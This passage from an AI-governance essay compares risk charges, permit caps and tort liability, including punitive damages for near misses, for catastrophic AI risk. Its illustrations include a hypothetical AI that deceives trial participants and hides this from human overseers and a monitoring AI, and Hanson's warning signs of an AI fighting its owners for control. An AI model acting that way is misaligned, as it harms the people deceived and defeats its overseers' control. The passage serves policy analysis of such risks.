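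Counting all the training compute that a company and its affiliates use in a year would close most of this gap. Permits for probability avoid the gap in principle, because they apply to the finished system no matter how the developer built it. But assessors would still have to know the system exists, and large training runs are one of the main ways they would find out.

### Risks that do not add up

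One reader of *Risk Contracts* objected to subtracting each new risk from a budget. If someone plays Russian roulette seven times with a six-chambered revolver, spinning the cylinder each time, the risks add up to 7/6 of a life, but the real chance of death is 72%. The objection is correct but hardly matters for small risks. For ten independent risks of one in a million, addition overstates the total by less than one part in 200,000.

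Overlapping risks are a more serious problem. In the earlier case of two models that could each help terrorists, each alone adds 10 units of risk, but together they add only 12. If the regulator requires 10 permits for each model, the registry records 20 units instead of 12. If one developer then withdraws its model and sells its 10 permits to a third developer, whose system adds 10 units of an unrelated risk, such as escaping human control, the registry still records 20 units, but the actual risk has risen from 12 to 20.

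To prevent this, the regulator could set an exchange rate for each sale. Withdrawing the seller's model lowers the total by only 2 units, so the buyer should receive 2 permits for the 10 that the seller gives up. Frontier developers would trade rarely enough for the regulator to examine every sale. But each pair of developers would then face a different rate, and the regulator would decide much of what trading was meant to determine.

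## Choosing between a fixed price and a fixed limit

A charge fixes the price of risk, and a permit market fixes the amount. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the choice matters because regulators do not know in advance what safety will cost.

### Weitzman's formula

If a regulator knew the developers' costs, a charge and a cap would have the same effect. In the first example above, a charge of $80 million per unit and a cap of 10 units both lead developers A and B to cut 10 of their 20 risk units. Their combined marginal cost rises by $8 million with each unit they cut.

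Now suppose that marginal cost is equally likely to turn out $40 million higher or $40 million lower than the regulator expects, and that the regulator must choose a policy before finding out which. Under the charge, the developers cut 5 units if safety is expensive, leaving 15, and cut 15 if it is cheap, leaving 5. Under the cap, 10 units remain in both cases, but the permit price is $120 million if safety is expensive and $40 million if it is cheap.

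If a catastrophe would cost $80 trillion, each unit does $80 million of expected harm. The charge then produces the right amount of safety in both cases. When safety is expensive, the cap makes developers cut five extra units at an average cost of $100 million each, which wastes $100 million. When safety is cheap, the cap leaves five units that developers could have removed for an average of $60 million each, which also wastes $100 million. The charge is therefore worth $100 million a year more than the cap.

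The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let *q* be the number of units cut, *q\** the number that the best cap would require, and *α* the unexpected part of marginal cost, which averages zero and has variance *σ²*. Near *q\**, the two marginal curves are roughly straight lines:

*marginal cost = C′ + α + C″(q − q\*)*

*marginal benefit = B′ + B″(q − q\*)*

*C″* is the slope of marginal cost. *B″* is the slope of marginal benefit, which is zero or negative because each further cut is usually worth no more than the one before. The best cap makes *B′* equal to *C′*, and the best charge equals *C′* too. Developers cut risk until their marginal cost equals the charge, so they miss *q\** by

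*x = q − q\* = −α / C″*

This changes the benefit by *B′x + B″x²/2* and the cost by *(C′ + α)x + C″x²/2*. Subtracting the second from the first and averaging over all values of *α* gives the advantage of the charge over the cap:

*Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)*

With *σ²* = 1 and *C″* = 2, the charge is better when marginal benefit is nearly flat (*B″* = −0.1 gives +0.24), and the cap is better when it is steep (*B″* = −10 gives −1). The two perform equally well when *B″* = −2, because marginal benefit then falls as fast as marginal cost rises.

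A regulator can safely fix the price when the marginal benefit of safety is flat, because the right price is then almost the same whatever safety costs. When marginal benefit is steep, the right quantity barely changes with cost, so the regulator can safely fix the quantity instead. Weitzman's extreme example of the steep case is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering airlines a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but people would die if too few came.

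Uncertainty about the size of the harm does not appear in the formula. If a catastrophe were ten times as harmful as the regulator assumed, the charge would be too low and the cap too loose, and on average these errors do equal damage. But the slope of marginal cost matters a great deal. If *C″* were only 0.05, the formula would give −10 even with the nearly flat marginal benefit slope of −0.1, because a small error in the charge would change the risk enormously. Weitzman concluded that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can, and that cautious planners who are unsure of both slopes may prefer quantities.

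A charge does better when it replaces fixed quotas for many different producers, because it shifts work to those with the lowest costs. In the steep case, the result of −1 improves to −0.17 with three developers whose costs vary independently, and becomes positive with six. This advantage matters less for frontier AI because developers use similar chips and methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together. Tradable permits would also shift work to the developers with the lowest costs.

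### What the rule applies to

If the regulated quantity is the probability of a catastrophe with a fixed loss, the marginal benefit of reducing it is almost constant. Each extra unit of independent risk adds about $80 million in expected loss, and only about $80 less than the unit before it, because the same catastrophe can happen only once. Marginal cost in the example rises by $8 million per unit, so the formula clearly favors a charge over a fixed limit.

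A fixed limit could work better than a price for computing power or capability, because danger might jump at a threshold, such as when a model becomes able to copy itself to outside servers and keep running there. Suppose that training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations adds 1,000 risk units, or $80 billion of expected harm, while smaller models add almost none. A limit just below that threshold prevents nearly all the harm. A charge on each operation works only if it is high enough that no developer chooses to cross the threshold. Weitzman thought that in emergencies and similar cases "it doesn't pay to 'fool around' with prices".

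Such a limit should probably apply to each developer separately. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, as with computing power near a threshold. If two developers each stay just below a threshold of 10²⁷ operations and one sells some of its allowance to the other, total computing power stays the same, but the buyer can now build the dangerous model.

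All this assumes that the regulator knows where the threshold is. Suppose instead that it could be anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ operations, with every 1% increase in computing power equally likely to cross it. Each 1% increase then adds about $170 million of expected harm. Because expected harm now rises steadily instead of jumping at a known point, most of the case for a limit disappears.

Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested the threshold argument in a simulation of the world economy. In the most extreme case, warming did little damage below three degrees and destroyed the economy above four. The best tax and the best cap on emissions each gained over $34 trillion by preventing the catastrophe. The cap gained over $600 billion more than the tax, which was less than 2% of the total gain. The cap's advantage never exceeded 10% for the damage curves Pizer tried, and the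 tax did better unless six degrees of warming would destroy about half of economic output.

The cap's advantage was small partly because a limit on emissions does not guarantee a particular temperature. A cap that was certain to keep warming below three degrees had to be strict enough for the most sensitive climate in the model, which made it stricter than necessary in most others. A limit on computing power has the same flaw. Better algorithms could make smaller amounts of computing power dangerous, so the regulator would have to set the limit well below the level that seems dangerous today.

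The comparison may overstate how well a tax on AI would work. In Pizer's simulation, a high enough tax always prevents the catastrophe, but an AI developer in a race might pay almost any tax to cross a threshold. *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman, 2010) later considered limits on greenhouse gases as a form of insurance.

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk, which their developers must then evaluate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports this use. Like the other computing thresholds in current law, this one is not an estimate of where danger jumps. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost thresholds may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate risk well. Its strongest example is a duty to register large systems, which does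 little harm if the threshold is in the wrong place. A ban at the wrong threshold could be very expensive. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies would restructure to stay below any cutoff.

### When costs and harm rise together

Weitzman's main formula assumes that surprises about the cost of safety are unrelated to surprises about its benefits. Suppose instead that a unit of risk does $120 million of harm when safety is expensive and $40 million when it is cheap. The right amount to cut is now 10 units in both cases, which the cap achieves exactly. An $80 million charge makes developers cut too little when the harm is high and too much when it is low. The charge's $100 million advantage becomes a $100 million disadvantage, even though marginal benefit is still flat within each case.

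In a footnote, Weitzman corrected for correlated uncertainty by subtracting the covariance of marginal cost and marginal benefit, divided by *C″*, from the charge's advantage. With *σ²* = 1, *C″* = 2 and *B″* = −0.1, a covariance of 0.5 changes that advantage from +0.24 to −0.01. Economists nevertheless treated uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice for two decades, according to *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* (Stavins, 1996). Stranlund (2015) writes in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* that when the uncertainties are correlated, constant marginal damage is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best policy.

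For AI, the cost of safety and the potential harm probably rise together. If models improve faster than expected, holding one back costs its developer more in lost sales, and the model may also be able to cause a larger disaster. The link could reverse after a frightening accident, because customers might insist on safer products, making safety cheaper for developers just as the danger became clearer. But a regulator that expects cost and harm to rise together has a good reason to prefer a cap, even if it measures risk in probabilities.

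Calculating any of these numbers requires a probability distribution for the cost of safety. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, argues that even climate economists lack one after decades of research, and compares policies by their worst expected outcome across all the distributions consistent with the evidence. If there is no evidence about how fast marginal costs rise, the best cap does better than the best tax by this measure. The response to a tax depends on how fast those costs rise, so in the worst case it could be far from what the regulator intended.

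Developers have much less experience reducing catastrophic AI risk than power companies have reducing emissions, so Hill's argument seems stronger for AI. But a regulator that looks only at the worst case ignores the gain from a charge if safety turns out to be cheap. In the first version of the example, that gain is half of the charge's advantage.

### Irreversible harm and private knowledge

Irreversible harm affects when a government should act and how strictly, but does not by itself make a fixed limit better than a fixed price. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, taxes set industry by industry still work when harm is irreversible, but they are higher and adoption of the new technology is slower. In their numerical example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%, because faster growth also increases the damage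 after a disaster. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, warns that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can mislead when harm is irreversible and the government could act later.

The case for a limit is stronger if developers learn things that the government does not. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone learns about the danger at the same rate. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a lab privately learns whether its technology is harmful while developing it, and the regulator does not know what the lab will learn or how quickly. The lab also wants to continue longer than the regulator wants it to, for instance because it bears only part of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best under the least favorable pattern of learning.

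Under a tax proportional to the amount of research, that pattern begins with a period in which the lab learns nothing. After that, each step without bad news makes the lab just optimistic enough to continue. A regulator with the same evidence would stop, because it would count the harm to everyone else. The lab may therefore continue until there is a disaster, and the regulator's losses have no upper bound.

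The best policy in the model is a fixed fee for entering the field, no further charge on research up to a limit, and a ban on research beyond it. Because research below the limit costs nothing extra, the lab responds fully to bad news and stops early if it learns that the technology is dangerous. The regulator can later raise or lower the limit, but only in response to its own evidence, not because the lab has grown more confident.

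The fixed fee would not reward a developer for making its AI model safer, and preparing for the worst possible pattern of learning may be too cautious. Koh and Sanguanmoo's economic model also limits the amount of research, and in their examples harm can grow exponentially with that amount. It therefore supports a limit on capability better than a limit on probability. If outside assessors could measure a developer's risk accurately, the developer's private optimism would not affect its bill.

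### The cost of slow corrections

A charge and a cap have different effects only while the regulator cannot adjust them. Weitzman noted that his comparison would not matter if planners could adjust either one continually and producers responded at once. For AI, the delay could be long compared with the pace of change, since a tax rate might stay fixed for a year and a new law might take several.

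Suppose the government sets the $80 million charge to meet a budget of 10 units a year, safety turns out to be more expensive than expected, and correcting the charge takes three years. Developers create 15 units a year, so the three-year total is 15 units over the budget. A cap would have kept developers within the budget but raised the permit price to $120 million for three years. The extra risk is worth accepting if each unit does $80 million of harm, but not if harm rises sharply once developers exceed the budget.

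*Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* finds that prices tend to suit harms that accumulate over many years, such as climate change, but that lasting surprises about cost strengthen the case for limits. Models with published weights are the closest equivalent for AI, because each release adds to the accumulated risk. Surprises about the cost of AI safety may also last, since a dangerous tendency that is hard to train out of one model will probably be hard to train out of the next.

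A badly chosen limit can also do serious harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a frontier developer that takes 18 months, at full speed, to get from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75%. The government wants to cap the monthly risk at about 1%, but also to delay development by no more than a year, because a longer delay could let a foreign rival catch up.

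Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so the research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, this would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the developer could not meet both the cap and the deadline. A cap on risk leaves the length of the delay uncertain, while fixing the share of computing power for each kind of research makes the delay predictable but leaves the risk uncertain.

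The figure for the productivity of safety research comes from forecasters' judgments, since nobody has measured how much that research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Gan's result still shows why a government might abandon a cap. If meeting the cap took two extra years and a rival were one year behind, the government would face intense pressure to loosen it.

### Risk ceilings as moral constraints

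The comparison so far sets the risk budget at the point where further safety is no longer worth its cost. Another view is that exposing people to more than a certain risk of death without their consent is wrong, however much money it would save. Some US health and environmental laws similarly prevent regulators, for the most part, from weighing costs against benefits.

On this view, a charge is acceptable only if it keeps risk below the ceiling even when safety is expensive. In the example, that requires a charge of $120 million, which leaves exactly 10 units of risk if safety is expensive and none if it is cheap. Developers therefore sometimes pay for far more safety than the ceiling requires, which a cap avoids. Trading under the cap is also compatible with the moral constraint if the catastrophe is human extinction, because everyone faces the same danger whichever developer creates it.

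The main difficulty is justifying a particular ceiling. Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting each frontier company to an existential risk of 1% a month. That is 10,000 risk units, a thousand times the yearly budget in the example. They acknowledge that this is enormous by the standards of aviation. They chose it by estimating how far the United States could reduce the risk while staying ahead of China. A ceiling chosen this way depends on the sacrifices that safety requires, so it can't also be a moral limit that holds regardless of them.

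A strict ceiling would also prohibit some projects that are expected to save more lives than they take. The model described earlier, which creates 90 risk units but prevents 1% of American deaths, would exceed a budget of 10 units even though it is expected to save about as many lives as it takes. If the same model prevented 2% of deaths, banning it would result in about 30,000 more deaths a year in expectation, counting only Americans. Defenders of the ceiling can reply that the people saved are not always the people put at risk, and that extinction is worse than an equal expected number of separate deaths.

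### Combining a price with a limit

A government can combine a fixed price with a fixed limit. Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed combining permits with charges in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. In the version that Pizer (1997) describes in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, the government issues a fixed number of permits but sells more at a set "trigger" price. The scheme works like a cap until permits reach that price, and then like a tax. The government can also set a price floor by buying back or withholding permits when their price falls too low.

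The table compares four policies for the two-developer example. A policy's loss is how far it falls short of the best result in each case, averaged over the two cases.

| Policy | Units left if safety is expensive | Units left if safety is cheap | Average loss if harm is always $80m per unit | Average loss if harm is $120m when safety is expensive and $40m when it is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
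| Charge of $80m | 15 | 5 | 0 | $100m |
| Cap of 10 units | 10 | 10 | $100m | 0 |
| Cap of 10 units, with prices kept between $60m and $100m | 12.5 | 7.5 | $25m | $25m |
| Charge of $80m, with a limit of 12 units | 12 | 5 | $18m | $58m |

The cap with a price range is never the best policy in the table, but it loses only a quarter as much as choosing wrongly between a simple charge and a simple cap. This makes it attractive to a regulator that does not know whether harm and cost rise together.

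In Pizer's 1997 climate simulation, the best tax gained $337 billion and the best permit system only $69 billion. The best hybrid, a permit system that also lets companies buy extra permits at a set price, did slightly better than the tax. A hybrid also reduced the damage from a badly chosen target. Returning emissions to their 1990 level was too strict, but it was much less costly if companies could buy extra permits for $100 per ton of carbon.

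A price floor would help developers plan, because permit prices are inherently more uncertain for companies than a tax (Aldy and Armitage, 2022). A developer deciding whether to spend $1 billion on safety research needs to know that permits will still be valuable when the research is finished. Without a floor, the permit price could fall to zero, as it did in Europe's early carbon market.

The price ceiling is more dangerous for AI than for carbon. If marginal cost rose by $100 million instead of $40 million, A and B would buy extra permits at $100 million each and cut nothing, leaving all 20 units of risk. The cap would then stop limiting risk when safety was hardest to achieve, which might also be when AI was most dangerous. A government could prevent this by selling at most two extra permits, which would limit risk to 12 units.

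A charge that rises with each additional unit of risk is another compromise. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) compares such charges with a later proposal by Weitzman, which combines a tax with a penalty for missing a target set for each company. Rising charges adapt better to unexpected costs, but developers then face different prices, so one might spend $100 million to remove a unit of risk while another leaves a unit that it could remove for $70 million. A developer could also lower its bill by splitting into several companies.

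The last policy in the table, a charge under an absolute limit, suits AI if most dangers grow gradually but a few capabilities would make a model far more dangerous. The charge would apply to the estimated probability of catastrophe, and the limit to those capabilities. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* instead suggests defining thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and giving companies incentives once they pass one. Incentives might be enough if the danger kept rising gradually beyond the threshold. But only a limit that it could not pay to exceed would stop a developer like the one in the earlier race, which gained more by skipping a safety test than it would have paid in charges.

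## Liability for harms too large to pay

A charge, a permit market and a fixed limit all require someone to estimate the risk in advance. Under liability, the price is instead the damages a developer expects to pay if something goes wrong. That price is too low if victims might fail to prove their case or if the developer could not pay them.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for an accident only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to a few activities that stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can always throw debris somewhere unexpected.

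Strict liability can also discourage people from doing dangerous things at all. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Under negligence, a careful driver who hit a pedestrian on the way would owe nothing, because few judges would let a jury question the choice of route. Under strict liability, the driver would have to pay, so he would take the long route only if the view was worth the extra risk to other people.

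According to Ramakrishnan, Weil applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that if current science cannot predict or prevent a model's dangerous behavior, there is no precaution a court could blame the developer for omitting. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent, just as it is negligent for a drug company to sell a drug too harmful for anyone to take.

Negligence also requires victims to show that the lack of care caused their injury. If a developer skipped a safety test, victims must show that the test would have changed what the developer did, which is difficult when nobody understands the model's inner workings. Ramakrishnan expects courts to relax this requirement, as they did for asbestos victims, and would let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

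The main argument for negligence is that courts can consider benefits to other people. Suppose a model would earn its developer $4 billion, give others $12 billion of benefits and cause $10 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer would not release it, although society would gain $6 billion from its release. Weil answers that the government should subsidize such benefits directly and still make developers pay for the harm.

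### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Shavell analyzed the problem in a 1986 paper. In the notation used earlier, a company that must pay for all the harm minimizes *x + p(x)h*. If its assets *A* are smaller than *h*, it can lose only *A*, so under strict liability it minimizes

*x + p(x)A*

and takes only as much care as it would if the accident could do no more than *A* of harm.

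Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures, or take none.

| Safety measures | Cost ($m) | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society ($m) | Developer's expected cost under strict liability ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
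| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive measures, but the developer would choose the basic ones. A negligence rule would do somewhat better. If courts treated the advanced measures as reasonable care, the developer could escape liability by spending $50 million, which is less than the $60 million expected cost of the basic measures. But if courts required the comprehensive measures, the developer would, on these figures, do better to buy the basic ones and risk bankruptcy, although Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would encourage the comprehensive measures too.

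Today's leading developers have far more than $5 billion. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. A developer with that much to lose would choose the comprehensive measures. But other disasters could cost many times more. The next table shows what such a developer would expect to pay for a 0.2% chance of each of four disasters. The figures for Hurricane Katrina and for Covid-19's cost to the United States are estimates quoted in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025).

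| Disaster as costly as | Loss | Multiple of $131 billion | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 1 | $250 million | $250 million |
| Weil's catastrophe | $1 trillion | 8 | $2 billion | $262 million |
| Covid-19 | $16 trillion | 122 | $32 billion | $262 million |
| Extinction, counting only Americans | $3.4 quadrillion | 26,000 | $6.8 trillion | Nothing |

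Halving the probability of the $16 trillion disaster would be worth $16 billion to society but only $131 million to the developer. A safeguard that limited the damage to $1 trillion without changing the probability would be worth $30 billion to society and nothing to the developer.

Cash is only a rough measure of what a company can lose. Its owners would also lose the value of the business, which gives them more reason to be careful. But victims would have to compete with other creditors, who could include suppliers of computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

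The incentive can weaken further once a disaster has happened. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so Ramakrishnan warns that it might race even faster in the hope of earning enough to survive. In the environmental field, studies have found strong evidence that companies do respond to being judgment-proof, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

### Punitive damages for near misses

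Weil proposes collecting damages while the developer can still pay them. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victims' own losses) equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe the developer risked.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces others into taking part, and it hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.

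The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, for instance because a system with more ambitious goals might have hidden its behavior until it could do much more damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. A company with $131 billion could pay the full $2.01 billion.

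In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one victim's punitive damages:

*S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)*

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. *Cₚ* is the victim's own loss, and *Cₜ* is the total payable harm expected from the system. *Eₚ* measures how much precautions against the victim's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by 10%. *Eₐ* is the average of this measure over all the payable harms.

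Suppose the system in the clinical trial also injured another 100 people by miscalculating doses, again at $100,000 each. Preventing deception has an *Eₚ* of 1, and preventing arithmetic errors has an *Eₚ* of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so each deceived participant receives about $16.7 million in punitive damages and each victim of a wrong dose about $3.3 million. Without the weighting, each of the 200 people would receive $10 million.

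Weil weights the cases because liability motivates a developer to avoid a particular kind of injury. A developer facing huge damages for wrong doses could add a calculator, which would do almost nothing to reduce the danger of a deceptive system. To avoid damages for deception, it would have to make the system more honest or watch it more closely, and either could also prevent a catastrophe.

### Legal limits and unreliable juries

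Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks victims could rarely prove against an AI developer. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about some cases, and thinks a developer would expose itself to punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by arguing that it could not have made the model safer. State courts or legislatures could also drop the requirement of malice or recklessness.

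The constitutional limit is harder to remove. Courts have been reluctant to allow punitive damages many times larger than the compensation because the Constitution guarantees due process, and the punitive damages in the clinical trial are 200 times larger. Weil points to some precedents for high multiples. Trout objects that nobody has used punitive damages this way, that it might violate due process, and that it would require a major change across all of tort law.

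Trout also expects courts to improvise their estimates of catastrophic risk, and expects those estimates to vary widely and ignore much of the available evidence. Weil suggests basing them on tests. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that it was capable of doing so and the chance that it would do so if capable. The jury would have to judge, without using hindsight, what a reasonable developer should have believed before releasing the system.

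A jury, unlike a regulator, would at least have a real failure to study. In the AXRP interview, Weil adds that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect.

Jury awards that are right on average are enough only if developers can afford to pay them. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, but half of juries would award $20 billion and the other half $180 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $131 billion would pay only about $76 billion on average, because it could not pay the larger award in full.

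### Rare near misses and hidden warnings

The $2 billion award gives the right incentive only if the developer was certain to have a near miss. If the chance was 10%, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. Weil's formula allows for this in principle, because *Cₜ* is the expected harm, which is smaller when near misses are unlikely. But Weil also suggests estimating *Cₜ* from the harm the system has actually done, which would remove this adjustment.

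Raising the award does not work when near misses are very rare. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, the award would have to be $200 billion, which is more than the developer has. The developer's $131 billion would not cover the required award if the chance were below about 1.5%. Higher awards would also make the constitutional problem worse, since a $20 billion award is already 2,000 times the participants' own losses.

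Large risks cause the same difficulty. The AI specialists' estimate in the earlier example was 39 risk units. At $3.4 billion per unit, a developer that created that much risk would owe $133 billion even if a near miss was certain.

Weil concedes that developers may take too much risk if they are confident that near misses will not occur. Trout similarly doubts that courts will find enough small harms linked to catastrophic risk. Misuse by criminals will probably produce many small cases before a large one, but an AI system that waited until it could seize control would injure nobody beforehand.

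Developers could also make near misses rarer without making a catastrophe less likely. Under Weil's formula, a developer that prevented half of the small injuries would still owe $2 billion in punitive damages, split among fewer victims. But if it prevented all of them, it would owe nothing, even if the catastrophic risk had not changed. It might do this by training a model to behave well in the everyday tasks that lead to lawsuits, or by using its riskiest systems only internally. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may do little to prevent large ones, but sees no strong reason to expect this.

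The threat of lawsuits may also discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. Internal evidence of a risk helps victims prove that the developer caused their injury and knew about the risk. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI, because society relies on developers to discover what their own models can do. Liability may give developers a reason to publish a model's weights, since victims of a cyberattack would then struggle to prove which model the attacker used.

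Weil's standard gives developers less reason to stay ignorant, because it covers what they should have known as well as what they knew. Legislatures could go further. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for and disclose harmful incidents or do not hire independent investigators.

Trout's last criticism is that punitive damages for a related but smaller harm give developers an indirect and noisy signal, so a developer worried about damages may see good lawyers as a better investment than safety work. A charge on estimated risk gives a clearer signal, if the government can estimate the risk.

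### Liability as a supplement to regulation

These weaknesses lead some scholars to give liability a smaller role. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Besides the judgment-proof problem, they note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because full liability seems unfair to them. Lawsuits can also take years, and courts deal poorly with harms such as election interference, which injure society without clearly injuring a particular person.

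If liability leaves each company to act on its own estimate of the damages it might owe, the companies that release the most dangerous models may be those that most underestimate the danger. Safety rules would bind them whatever they believed. Weil would instead require insurance, so that the insurer, a more cautious company, also has to judge the risk.

Van der Merwe and colleagues still see liability as useful. It already applies, while regulators have few rules for frontier AI. It would also reinforce any later rules, because courts treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence. And it can push companies to do more than the rules require, since compliance does not automatically protect them from lawsuits.

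Weil thinks this overestimates regulators. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so an agency can't just prescribe the right precautions, but a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to invent new ones. Weil accepts that liability has gaps. If one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and the added pressure leads another company to release something dangerous, no court would hold the first company responsible.

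Ramakrishnan's position has moved toward regulation. In a September 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan wrote that detailed regulation might be premature and preferred to build on tort law, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan concludes that such capabilities are now emerging and that strong regulation in advance is urgently needed.

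### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a simpler version of near-miss damages in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson argues that for every such disaster there are probably many near misses, and would make AI owners strictly liable for

*D = (M + H) × Fᴺ*

*D* is the damages, *H* is the harm to the victims, and the government chooses *M*, which is above 0, and *F*, which is above 1. *N* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

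- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from others

Suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 5. If a jury found three of these signs in the clinical trial, the developer would owe $1.4 billion. If it also found that the system could do a wide range of tasks, the developer would owe $6.9 billion. Because *M* is above zero, the developer would owe a large sum for a very near miss even if the victims lost almost nothing.

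Hanson wanted a policy that did not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, and his formula also gives juries less freedom than Weil's does. In the AXRP interview, Weil objects that the formula seems arbitrary, that most of the signs are matters of degree, and that all eight count equally. These flaws are serious because a single borderline answer can multiply the damages by five. But a legislature could enact a better formula of this kind, and Weil would welcome one if juries could easily estimate its inputs.

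Hanson would also give some of the money to a wider group than the victims. This would avoid the strange result in Weil's example, where people who lost $100,000 receive $20 million.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other frontier developers must cover whatever damages a failed developer cannot pay. The scheme is modeled on the state associations through which American insurers cover the obligations of bankrupt members. Most states already let a victim collect the full award from any one of several companies that caused an injury. Friedman's scheme would extend this liability to companies that had no part in the injury.

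Suppose four developers have $131 billion each, and one causes a $1 trillion catastrophe. That developer would pay everything it had, leaving $869 billion unpaid. If the other three were liable for equal shares of the rest, each would owe $290 billion and go bankrupt too. Victims would receive $524 billion instead of $131 billion. At a 0.2% chance of disaster, the industry would expect to lose about $1 billion instead of $262 million. The $1 billion is roughly half of the expected harm, but for a $16 trillion catastrophe the industry would bear only about 3% of the harm.

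The developer that causes the disaster loses $131 billion with or without the scheme, so its incentive does not change. The scheme would instead give its rivals a reason to monitor it, share safety tools with it and agree on common standards. Such cooperation could ease the race between developers, and Friedman would add an antitrust exemption to protect it. But a developer may struggle to monitor what a rival does with an unreleased model.

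Friedman would divide the bill by each company's risk, estimated from figures such as computing power and revenue. A company could then lower its share by shrinking but not by improving its safeguards, as with the old nuclear fees.

Friedman also considers making rivals pay before the responsible company goes bankrupt, because its collapse might interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology. This would create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. To counter this, Friedman suggests making the responsible company repay its rivals over time.

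### AI liability law in 2026

According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. No state court has clearly decided whether software is a product and therefore subject to product liability law, parts of which impose strict liability. Courts have also been slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability too.

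The first major lawsuits over general-purpose AI mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable users. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged their teenage son to kill himself, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. The dispute over testing is about whether OpenAI took reasonable care, which is the standard for negligence.

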